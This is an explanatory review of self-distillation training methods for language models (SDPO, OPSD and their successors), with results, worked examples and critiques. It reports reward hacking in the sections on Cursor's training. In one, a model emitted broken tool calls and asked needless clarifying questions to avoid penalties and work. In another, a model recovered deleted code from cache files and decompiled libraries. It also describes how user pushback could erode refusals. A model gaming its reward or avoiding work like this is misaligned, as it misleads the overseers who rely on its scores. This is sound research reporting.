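Most methods that combine critiques with a checkable reward, including RLTF's self-distillation, have the model write a second answer and then train on it. But a model can also use feedback to reassess the answer it has already written. If its program crashed on a division by zero, the model will often assign a lower probability to the code that caused the crash once it sees the error message. Training can then make that code less likely without generating a second answer.

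Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turned this idea into a training method called SDPO, short for self-distillation policy optimization.

### Rescoring an answer

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, as in GRPO. A program tests each answer y and returns feedback f, such as the type of error, the line number and the input that caused it. The same model then receives the question x with the feedback in its prompt, and computes how likely it would now be to write each token of the original answer. In this role the model is the self-teacher. Without the feedback, it is the student. Training reduces the difference between the two:

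$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, \text{stopgrad}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big]\Big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. *Stopgrad* holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed during the update. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

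In one example, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and received the feedback "Don't include n." The self-teacher's predictions differed from the student's almost only where the code sets the end of the range.

Suppose that the student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.6 and the self-teacher gives it 0.1. Its advantage is the log of the self-teacher's probability minus the log of the student's:

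$$A_t^{\text{SDPO}}(\hat y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \log\frac{0.1}{0.6} \approx -1.79$$

If a quarter of the answers in the group are correct, GRPO gives every token of this wrong answer an advantage of −0.25. It also scores only the tokens that the model wrote, while SDPO scores the alternatives too:

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
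|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus sign (written) | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.25 |
| Closing bracket | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.98 | none |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | none |

The update therefore makes the plus sign less likely and the closing bracket more likely. To save memory, SDPO scores the student's 100 most likely tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

The feedback can also include a correct answer from the same group. According to the published prompt template, the self-teacher receives a correct answer if the group has one, and the error message only if it doesn't. If the answer under review is correct, the self-teacher receives a copy of it, which makes that answer's tokens more likely. SDPO can learn from the error messages even when every answer in a group fails.

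Rescoring an existing answer is faster than writing a revision, because the model can process all the answer's tokens at once. The main difficulty is that the self-teacher changes whenever the student does. When these changes were unrestricted, training eventually broke down, and accuracy on a programming test never rose above 36.1%. With the self-teacher frozen at its starting weights, accuracy reached 48.8%. Two methods that let the self-teacher slowly follow the student reached 49.3% and 50.6%, so most of the benefit does not depend on the teacher improving.

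### Results on programming problems

The main test was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest problems from early 2025. After training with SDPO, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of them, compared with 41.2% after GRPO and 27.9% before training. SDPO's lead over GRPO, about ten problems, came mostly from the medium and hard ones. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers.

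The model apparently trained on the same problems it was scored on, because Hübotter and colleagues call this benchmark the training task. A random half of each problem's tests supplied the feedback, and the full set determined the score. The comparison with GRPO is fair because it trained under the same conditions, but the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 (40.5%) is not, because that model did not train on these problems.

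The self-teacher depended on both kinds of feedback. These are the students' scores by step 60 of training:

| What the self-teacher receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages | 39.9% |
| Correct answers from the group | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the student's own attempt | 44.5% |

With error messages alone, SDPO did no better than the 41.2% that GRPO reached by step 80. The large gain also required correct answers, which the model had produced itself. Adding the student's attempt to the prompt made the self-teacher's answers stay closer to that attempt. Before any training, the self-teacher's new answers produced the same test output as the student's 30% of the time with the attempt in the prompt, compared with 10% without it.

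In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer had the same advantage, as in GRPO. Accuracy was still higher than with GRPO. It rose further when each token had its own advantage, and was highest when the alternative tokens at each position had them too. The feedback evidently helps to judge the whole answer as well as to find the faulty part.

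SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback in its prompt. Among Qwen3 models, its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest models and grew with model size. SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

### Results without written feedback

Many tasks only indicate whether an answer is right or wrong, but SDPO can still use correct answers from the group as feedback on the wrong ones. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on science questions and on choosing the right software tool for a request, with Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model. They report that after five hours of training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

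One of the ten comparisons, Olmo on chemistry, accounts for about 70% of SDPO's gain over GRPO. SDPO scored 80.0% there, and GRPO scored 56.7%. GRPO did better on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo. The averages also come from settings chosen to work well across all tasks. When the researchers tuned both methods separately for each task, GRPO's chemistry score with Olmo rose to 67.7%, and SDPO's overall lead shrank from more than 3 points to 2.7.

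SDPO's answers were also much shorter, averaging 256 tokens for Qwen and 344 for Olmo, compared with 821 and 1,095 for GRPO. On one multiple-choice question about how a molecule divides between oil and water, the GRPO-trained model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times, repeated the same calculation four times and chose the wrong option. The SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens, but it made some general remarks about polarity and then called one of the four options a reasonable estimate, which is closer to an educated guess than a calculation. A self-teacher with a correct answer in its prompt has little need to hesitate or check. The student won't have that answer, and later researchers found that learning this style can do harm.

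Training on one task often lowers performance on others. After training on programming, the average score on four unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. It fell to 41.4% with fine-tuning on correct answers written by the self-teacher, a method much like imitating revised answers. SDPO learned the most and had the smallest drop, but its creative writing score still fell from 13.7% to 11.1%.

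### Training on a single hard problem

Because SDPO can learn from failures alone, Hübotter and colleagues also applied it to one programming problem at a time, updating the model after every 16 attempts. They chose nine problems that the untrained model almost never solved in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts by the untrained model and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the earlier feedback in the prompt.

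According to the paper's summary, SDPO needs a third as many attempts for the same chance of success. This holds at one point on the curve, where the chance of success is 22%. The mean number of attempts before a solution, counting each failure as 2,750 attempts, fell only from 2,180 to 1,739.

At first, the self-teacher failed to solve most of the problems in this experiment, including some easier ones, even with feedback on an earlier attempt. Its scores were still good enough to guide the student towards a solution. A critic can apparently help with a problem it can't solve, provided it can tell which parts of an attempt are wrong.

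### Mixing the self-teacher with the reward

GRPO's updates are noisy, but averaged over many answers they point towards higher expected reward. SDPO's advantages come from how the model's token probabilities change once the feedback is in its context. The self-teacher may misinterpret an error message, or lower the probability of a harmless token because it now assigns more probability to another style. More samples won't remove these errors, so SDPO is a biased way of increasing the reward, though its signal is less noisy than GRPO's.

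Hübotter and colleagues also tried a weighted sum of the two:

$$A = \lambda A^{\text{GRPO}} + (1-\lambda) A^{\text{SDPO}}$$

They set λ to 0.9, so the faulty plus sign gets 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−1.79), or about −0.40. A token on which the student and self-teacher agree gets about −0.23, so the error still gets a lower value, though by a smaller margin.

The mixture did much better than SDPO alone with the smallest Qwen3 model, whose judgement is least reliable. With stronger models, including Qwen3-8B, it did slightly worse. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that the reward signal can be harmful when the starting model is strong, but one value of λ on one benchmark is limited evidence for that.

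A bias away from the task reward may be desirable when the feedback is a safety correction. Suppose the delivery robot goes straight with probability 0.9, arrives on time, and then receives the comment that it passed too close to the child. With the comment in its input, it would go straight with probability 0.3. The self-teacher's advantage is then −1.10 for going straight and +1.95 for the wide arc, even though the trip succeeded. The task advantages are +0.06 for going straight and −0.54 for the wide arc.

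With equal weights, the sums are −0.52 for going straight and +0.70 for the arc, so the robot moves away from the child. With λ at 0.9, the sums are −0.06 and −0.29, and the robot becomes even more likely to go straight. SDPO as published wouldn't use the comment at all, because it gives a successful attempt only a copy of itself as feedback. Changing that is easy, but somebody would still have to choose λ, and so decide again how to weigh safety against punctuality.

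### A hint at one faulty turn

In a long task, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, and receive one reward at the end. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, a code editor company, used a self-teacher to correct individual mistakes in such tasks. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's coding model, released in May 2026.

Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and still finishes the task. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. To correct it, the training system inserts a short hint into the context at that turn, such as a reminder listing the available tools. The hint lowers the probability of the wrong tool and raises that of a valid one. A KL loss then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only. The reward for the whole task still applies.

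According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company dealt with such behaviour in the previous model by adding rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as making a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. The final reward applied to every token in the rollout, so a penalty lowered the total without showing which turn was faulty or what to do there, whereas a hint shows both.

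The hint is meant to teach the model exactly how to fix one behaviour without spoiling the broader training objective. TechTalks' *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026) says it does so, but Cursor has published no separate measurement of the hint's effect. The improvement from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 doesn't isolate that effect, because Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Outside rankings, such as the index of coding agents in *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* that puts Composer 2.5 third, don't isolate it either, because they rate the whole model. Cursor also doesn't explain how it finds the faulty turns or who writes the hints.

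The design suits safety corrections because it can correct a harmful step in a task that otherwise went well. But the reward for the whole task can still encourage other harmful steps. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, Cursor had removed a feature from a program, and the model had to write it again. In one case, the model worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an outside library. Cursor found these tricks with monitoring tools, and a hint can target a trick only after somebody has noticed it.

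### Learning from what users write next

Users often correct chatbots without being asked. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million real ChatGPT conversations. In about 27% of the messages, users asked for another attempt and gave feedback on the last one, such as a request for more detail. Users expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1%.

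Jin and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers with the help of these messages. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, and trained the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. As a control, they did the same with new answers that the model wrote without the user's message or the original answer. On the first test below, a language model compared the answers with ChatGPT's in real conversations. The second, AlpacaEval, uses standard prompts:

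| Training | Wins in real conversations | Wins on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| New answers, without the user's message | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's message | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Without the user's message, the model still made about 70% of the gain in real conversations and nearly all of it on AlpacaEval. The pattern was similar for Scheurer and colleagues' critiques of summaries. The users' messages helped the model suit the people who wrote them more than they improved its general quality.

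The reward model's filter also mattered a great deal. Without it, the gain in real conversations was only 2.5 points. Users' messages can be unclear, contradict an earlier request or ask for something harmful, and a rewrite that follows them may be worse than the original. In the maths experiment, simulated users only pointed out which step looked wrong. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the experiment had no control without the comments.

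*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied SDPO to the same kind of data. This avoids writing and filtering new answers. The user's next message goes into the self-teacher's prompt as a hint about how to answer. If someone asks for only a yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains, the self-teacher lowers the probability of the extra words.

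They trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback, and then, for comparison, on 14,000 chosen at random:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding requests | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
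| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The model improved slightly on every test when the conversations contained feedback. With random conversations, it improved on some tests and got slightly worse on others. This is better than one might expect from unfiltered chat, probably because irrelevant messages have little effect. If a user asks for an email and then types "What is 27\*4?", the self-teacher's probabilities hardly change, so the advantages are close to zero.

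A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding requests. The logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than from the models being trained, which adds another source of bias. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so the improvement with SDPO didn't come from copying them.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

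Such quick adaptation is also a risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method has no way to distinguish a well-meant correction from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request and the user replies "stop lecturing me and answer", the self-teacher may lower the probability of the refusal. They suggest adding principles to the self-teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets such messages, but did not test this. None of their benchmarks measured whether the model became less safe.

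### Users' reactions as a reward

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes another system at Cursor that learns from users, here by turning their reactions into a reward. It collects billions of tokens from use of the current model, scores them, updates the weights and checks the new version on a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed also keeps the training data close to what the current model would write.

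In an A/B test comparing the new version of the model with the old one, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and do not specify whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. But the results come from real users at work, which is rare in this field.

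The model also found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to produce broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because the system at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose an edit scores 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the edit scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example carries no penalty, so a broken call is the better choice. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

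The model's second trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the team noticed and changed the reward. This behavior is harder to fix cleanly because asking is often the right thing to do. For example, an agent should check that it has understood before deleting somebody's files. A reward based only on edits can't distinguish such caution from avoiding work, and a penalty for asking could discourage both.

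Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulated test to catch a model cheating, because people who want something done will complain if it isn't, but this applies only to faults that users notice. If the model writes code with a security hole and the user keeps it without noticing, the system records a success.

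## Later tests of the self-teacher

SDPO beat GRPO on programming problems, but the model was scored on the same problems it had trained on. Over the following months, other researchers tested self-teachers on new problems, examined which parts of a response the teacher penalized, and proposed fixes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) counts more than two hundred works in the field by August.

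Many of these works concern a closely related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which appeared within days of SDPO. The two differ in their *privileged information*, the material in the self-teacher's prompt that the student won't have when deployed. OPSD uses a reference solution from the training data, while SDPO uses a correct answer from the model's own group, an error message, or both. Only the error message is feedback on what the student wrote, so evidence against OPSD isn't necessarily evidence against training on corrections.

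### Practised problems and new ones

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, split LiveCodeBench v6 into two halves and trained on only one of them. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps on three models, four times each. The table gives the change in the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | SDPO, practised problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
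|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO learned to solve the practised problems, since its programs passed tests not used in training, but the skill did not carry over to other problems. It also produced fewer distinct programs per practised problem than GRPO, which suggests memorization. On the practised problems, SDPO led GRPO at 80 steps, about where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen3 models.

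In SDPO's defence, half of this benchmark is only about 65 problems, which is very few to learn programming from. With Qwen3-8B, the 6-point gap between the methods amounts to about four problems. The test doesn't show how SDPO would do with thousands of training problems. Memorizing also does no harm when the aim is to solve one hard problem, which is where SDPO's ability to learn from failures alone seemed most useful.

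On science questions and tool use, Qwen3-8B was about equally accurate with both methods when tested on the subject it had trained on (66.1% on average with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO). SDPO kept its lead in chemistry, which had supplied most of its original advantage. Training on any one of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while GRPO raised it by about 1. After SDPO training on physics, accuracy at choosing software tools fell from 57.9% to 12.5%, although that figure varied widely between runs. The self-teacher's prompt in these experiments contained correct answers but no written feedback.

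### Whether the teacher uses the solution

OPSD's original maths experiments used Qwen3 models, which have an optional *thinking* mode in which they write out long reasoning before answering. The teacher had thinking on and the student had it off, so they differed in two ways, and either could explain the gains.

Adhinarta and colleagues varied them separately, with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and with Olmo. They also gave some teachers no solution, or the solution to a different problem. Before training, Qwen3-8B averaged 19.3% on three maths competitions with thinking off. Afterwards it averaged:

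| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Thinking teacher | Non-thinking teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's | 33.2% | 19.1% |

Giving the teacher the right solution worked no better than giving it a wrong one and, when the teacher had thinking on, much worse than giving it none. The students picked up the habit of thinking. Their answers grew to several times their former length, and many contained a stray end-of-thinking marker, although thinking was off. When tested with thinking on, the same students gained only 1 to 2 points, whichever solution the teacher had.

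Adhinarta and colleagues also examined the updates themselves. If J is the expected reward on new problems and training takes a small step of size η in direction g, then

$$J(\theta + \eta g) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta J,\; g\rangle$$

A small step therefore helps only if g points partly the same way as the reward gradient. The cosine between the two measures this, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. On new programming problems with Qwen3-8B, the cosine was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. With Olmo, it was 0.42 for GRPO and 0.06 for SDPO. In maths, all 24 versions of OPSD with Qwen3 models had negative cosines. The self-teacher's updates were far less noisy than GRPO's, but they consistently pointed in an unhelpful direction.

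This last measurement deserves less weight than the accuracy figures. It describes one tiny step from the untrained model and is a poor predictor of training results. Imitating the reference solutions also had a negative cosine, −0.075, yet it raised Qwen3-8B to 50.0%, more than any method in the table. The comparison also favours GRPO, because a GRPO gradient served as the estimate of the reward gradient.

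### What the student cannot know

Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one by algebra and one by drawing an extra line, and that reference solutions to such problems use each method half the time. With an algebraic solution in its prompt, the self-teacher gives algebra a probability of 0.9 as the first step. With the other solution in its prompt, it gives algebra 0.1. The student has only the problem, so it can't tell which solution the teacher has. Its best policy is to give each method 0.5, and its average loss is then

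$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

No amount of reasoning ability would lower this number. It is the *mutual information* between the teacher's next token and the hidden solution, a measure of how much the solution reveals about the token to somebody who already has the problem and the text so far. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that OPSD's loss always splits this way:

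$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^{*} + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

Here L\* is the student's distance from the average teacher, which training can reduce to zero. I is the mutual information between the token Y_t and the solution R, given the problem X and the earlier tokens.

The second term doesn't depend on the student's weights, so on average it has no effect on the gradient. But training uses a few examples at a time, so a problem with an algebraic solution pushes the student towards algebra, and the next problem pushes it back. Early on, these pushes are small compared with the useful part of the update. Once the student is close to the average teacher, they make up most of it. The network can still lower its loss by memorizing which solution came with each training problem, which is called *privileged-information leakage*.

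Yang and colleagues found that accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the model increasingly referred to material it didn't have. In one answer it wrote, "But wait, the reference solution says 'No'", although its prompt contained no reference solution. When the teacher was instead a larger model with the same prompt as the student, the distance between teacher and student shrank steadily. *CEPO* (2026) reports that OPSD and SDPO both ended with lower scores than the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

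The theory doesn't fit well with Adhinarta and colleagues' result. If removing the solution barely changes the teacher's predictions, as in the attempt they show, then little of the solution can leak through those predictions. How much can leak evidently depends on the model and the prompt, and Yang and colleagues used a model that also takes images.

Their repair, RLSD, lets the task reward decide whether a token becomes more or less likely and uses the self-teacher only to decide by how much. As *CEPO* sets it out, the answer's advantage A becomes

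$$\hat{A}_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\Big], \qquad w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\text{sign}(A)}$$

where P_T and P_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the written token, and clip keeps the weight within a narrow range. Take the faulty plus sign in `range(1, n + 1)`, which the student gave 0.6 and the self-teacher 0.1. The answer is wrong, with an advantage of −0.25, so w is 6. With ε at 0.2 and λ at 1, the weight stops at 1.2 and the plus sign gets −0.30.

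Yang and colleagues report that RLSD stayed stable and did better after 200 steps than GRPO did after 400. But RLSD, like GRPO, learns nothing when every answer in a group fails. It also couldn't teach the delivery robot to keep its distance, because the parent's comment could shrink the task advantage of going straight from +0.06 to +0.048 but never make it negative.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, keep the self-teacher in charge but move its target towards the student wherever the two disagree. At each token they measure the disagreement d_t with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the two distributions and takes each one's mean KL distance from that average. They then set

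$$\pi_{\text{target}} \propto \pi_{\text{teacher}}^{\,1-\alpha_t}\;\pi_{\text{student}}^{\,\alpha_t}, \qquad \alpha_t = 2\alpha_{\max}\big(\sigma(\beta d_t) - 0.5\big)$$

When there is no disagreement, α_t is 0 and the target is the teacher. As disagreement becomes strong, α_t approaches its maximum, set at 0.15. The disagreement at the faulty plus sign is 0.16, so with β at 50, α_t is almost 0.15. This raises the target for the plus sign from 0.10 to 0.14 and lowers the target for the closing bracket from 0.80 to 0.75.

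Li and colleagues report a sizeable effect from this small change. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on science questions averaged 60.5% accuracy with GRPO, 63.4% with SDPO and 65.1% with DemoPSD. On GPQA, a harder set of graduate-level questions, SDPO's chemistry score fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training. SDPO's final average across three subjects was 46.5%, compared with 54.4% for DemoPSD. However, the researchers tuned β separately for each subject, and in biology one of the two settings they report did no better than SDPO.

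DemoPSD took accuracy on GPQA as a sign of reduced leakage and did not count leaks directly. Its proof that leakage falls is also weaker than it sounds. The proof measures leakage by the squared gap between teacher and student, which the method multiplies by (1 − α_t)². Since α_t is at most 0.15, the measure falls by at most 28%. The teacher may disagree with the student because a hidden solution has biased it or because the student has made a mistake, and DemoPSD weakens the signal in both cases. In the `range` example, the teacher's disagreement corrected the student's mistake.

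### Fewer second thoughts

Models that reason at length often earn their accuracy by changing their minds. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has no reason to. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five thinking models with OPSD, and all five lost accuracy on maths competitions, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A control with the smallest one, Qwen3-1.7B, isolates the cause unusually well:

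| Teacher | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0% |
| The student itself with the solution | 30.8% |

The same larger teacher helped the student when teaching without the solution but hurt the student's performance when given the solution. This is consistent with the small gains that Adhinarta and colleagues found when testing with thinking on, because their students had thinking off during training. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training, Qwen3-4B also kept its accuracy (59.1% before and 59.0% after).

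The damage from OPSD depended on how long the model could write. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. At 32,000 to 38,000 tokens, where the untrained models made their largest gains, the trained models matched them or did worse. OPSD made answers about a fifth shorter at these limits, which helps only when the limit is low. OPSD did less harm when the teacher was given only the final answer instead of a full solution.

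To see what was lost, the researchers looked for *forks*, places where the teacher's most likely next token had a probability below 0.25, leaving several continuations open. In a thinking model's attempts, putting a full solution in the teacher's prompt cut the median share of forks from 8.3% of tokens to 3.5%. The share hardly changed in the attempts of a model that doesn't think at length. The teacher also gave lower probabilities than the student to words that signal second thoughts. In one attempt that reached the right answer, it made the word "but" about 330,000 times less likely than the student had.

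The trained models did use fewer such words, but not by much. Words for backtracking fell from 6.45 to 6.29 per thousand tokens, and words for checking from 1.63 to 1.35. Kaur and colleagues don't claim that this caused the fall in accuracy, and the changes seem too small to explain it on their own.

Robert and Qader call the narrowing of a model's reasoning paths *collapse* and regard it as the main symptom of trouble in the field. They name three ways to control it. The first is to change the training signal, through which tokens count and which divergence measures the gap between teacher and student. DemoPSD takes this approach. The second is to change what the teacher has in its prompt, such as giving it an answer instead of a solution. The third is to change how the teacher is updated during training and when its guidance fades. OPSD freezes its teacher at the starting weights, while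 SDPO lets it follow the student slowly.

Robert and Qader also explain why results in this field conflict so often. Two runs of the same model can differ by 15 points on a test as small as AIME, and even a random training signal can raise the scores of Qwen models. They ask for controls that put irrelevant information in the teacher's prompt, a test that OPSD later failed. Their review covers only mathematical reasoning, so its evidence comes mostly from reference solutions.

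### Looking for the mistake

A self-teacher scores the student's attempt without writing anything, so it has no chance to compare the attempt with the solution step by step. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the self-teacher's probabilities change where the student makes mistakes.

They collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and maths problems. One language model marked the faulty sentences, and two others had to agree. The researchers then measured the teacher's reaction in the 20 tokens after the first mistake and compared it with the reaction after correct sentences in the same attempt. The results for Qwen3-1.7B are in standard deviations, over three sets of problems. A useful teacher should have a high number in the middle column and a negative one on the right:

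| In the teacher's prompt | Extra change in predictions after the mistake | Extra change in the probability of the student's tokens there |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 to +0.14 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 to +0.99 | −0.90 to −0.54 |
| Critique by the model itself | +0.16 to +0.25 | −0.14 to −0.07 |

With the solution in its prompt, the teacher's token probabilities barely changed at mistakes. Its scores, averaged over a whole attempt, couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones to the same problem. With a critique, the probabilities changed in the right place and in the right direction. GPT-5.2 had the same reference solution when it wrote the critique, so the critique helped because it already contained the results of comparing the attempt with the solution, although GPT-5.2 is also a much stronger model. The model's own critiques had a weaker effect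 because only about a fifth of them quoted a sentence near a real mistake. On logic puzzles, however, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo teacher lowered the probability of the student's faulty tokens almost as much with a solution as with a critique.

Each critique quoted a faulty sentence and gave a reason. When the researchers removed one part at a time, they found that the quote mattered most for making the teacher react in the right place, and the reason mattered most for lowering the probability of the faulty continuation. Critiques also made the teacher more likely to express doubt, which full solutions had suppressed. On logic puzzles, a word such as "Wait" or "But" was the teacher's most likely next word at 24% of the positions examined after a mistake, compared with 8% after correct sentences. With a reference solution, it was 5% after both.

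There is less evidence from training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on 320 puzzles for 100 steps and tested it on 300 larger ones. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding a teacher with critiques raised this by 5.5 points, and adding a teacher with reference solutions raised it by 5.8. The gain from solutions is hard to reconcile with the claim that a solution gives the teacher almost nothing useful. Using both critiques and solutions raised accuracy to 60.6%, so the two seem to contribute different things. When the student wrote its own critiques, accuracy was 59.3%, and writing them took 6% of training time. The critic always had the correct solution, so these results don't show that a model can find its mistakes unaided.

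### Moving towards a better teacher

Even a teacher that earns more reward than the student can make the student worse for a while, depending on the loss. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show this for the reverse KL divergence, which SDPO uses. For a small idealized step of size η, the student's average reward changes by about

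$$-\eta\;\text{Cov}_{\pi}\!\left(r,\; \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_T}\right)$$

where π is the student and π_T the teacher. The step helps if the answers the student overuses, compared with the teacher, tend to be its poor ones. The teacher's average reward doesn't appear in the formula at all.

Their argument uses three possible answers, excellent, mediocre and bad. The numbers below are one example, with η at 0.1:

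| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After a reverse-KL step | After a forward cross-entropy step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 2% | 60% | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 88% | 10% | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 10% | 30% | 12.8% | 12.0% |
| Average reward | | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.451 | 0.479 |

The student gives the mediocre answer too often, so the reverse-KL step takes probability away from it. Most of that probability goes to the bad answer, because the step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current value, and the student hardly ever gives the excellent answer.

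The remedy is the forward cross-entropy, which weights answers by the teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_y \pi_T(y)\,\log \pi(y)$$

Here a small step moves every probability the same fraction, η, of the way to the teacher's. The bad answer still becomes more common, but a teacher with a higher average reward than the student always raises the student's average reward, by η times the difference. In this example, the increase is 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019.

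If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could copy it exactly, both losses would eventually bring the student to 0.65, so the setback in the table would be temporary. The setback matters more when the teacher keeps changing or has information that the student can't reproduce. Forward cross-entropy doesn't solve every problem. According to Robert and Qader, OPSD already uses the forward KL and limits how much any single token can count. The forward KL differs from forward cross-entropy only by a constant when the teacher is fixed, yet OPSD's updates still pointed away from the reward gradient in Adhinarta and colleagues' tests. The guarantee assumes that the teacher is better than the student, and a reference solution in the prompt may not make it better.

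Agrawal and colleagues make a second change in their method, DistIL. SDPO compares teacher and student one token at a time and ignores how each token affects what follows. DistIL also penalises a token for disagreements between teacher and student later in the answer. If the delivery robot turns into a narrow street and passes too close to a child there, SDPO would correct only how closely it passed, while DistIL could also discourage the turn. The researchers report better results than SDPO, OPSD and GRPO in science, programming and maths. DistIL can also learn from samples of what the teacher would do, without access to the teacher's probabilities, so a person could take the teacher's place.

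### From solutions to corrections

The strongest evidence against self-teachers comes from experiments that gave the teacher reference solutions. Yang, Kaur and their colleagues did this, as did Adhinarta and colleagues in maths. DemoPSD and the repeated science experiments used the model's own correct answers. Only the programming test included error messages, and there the teacher often had a correct answer as well as the message or in place of it. None of these studies shows what happens on new problems when the teacher has only error messages.

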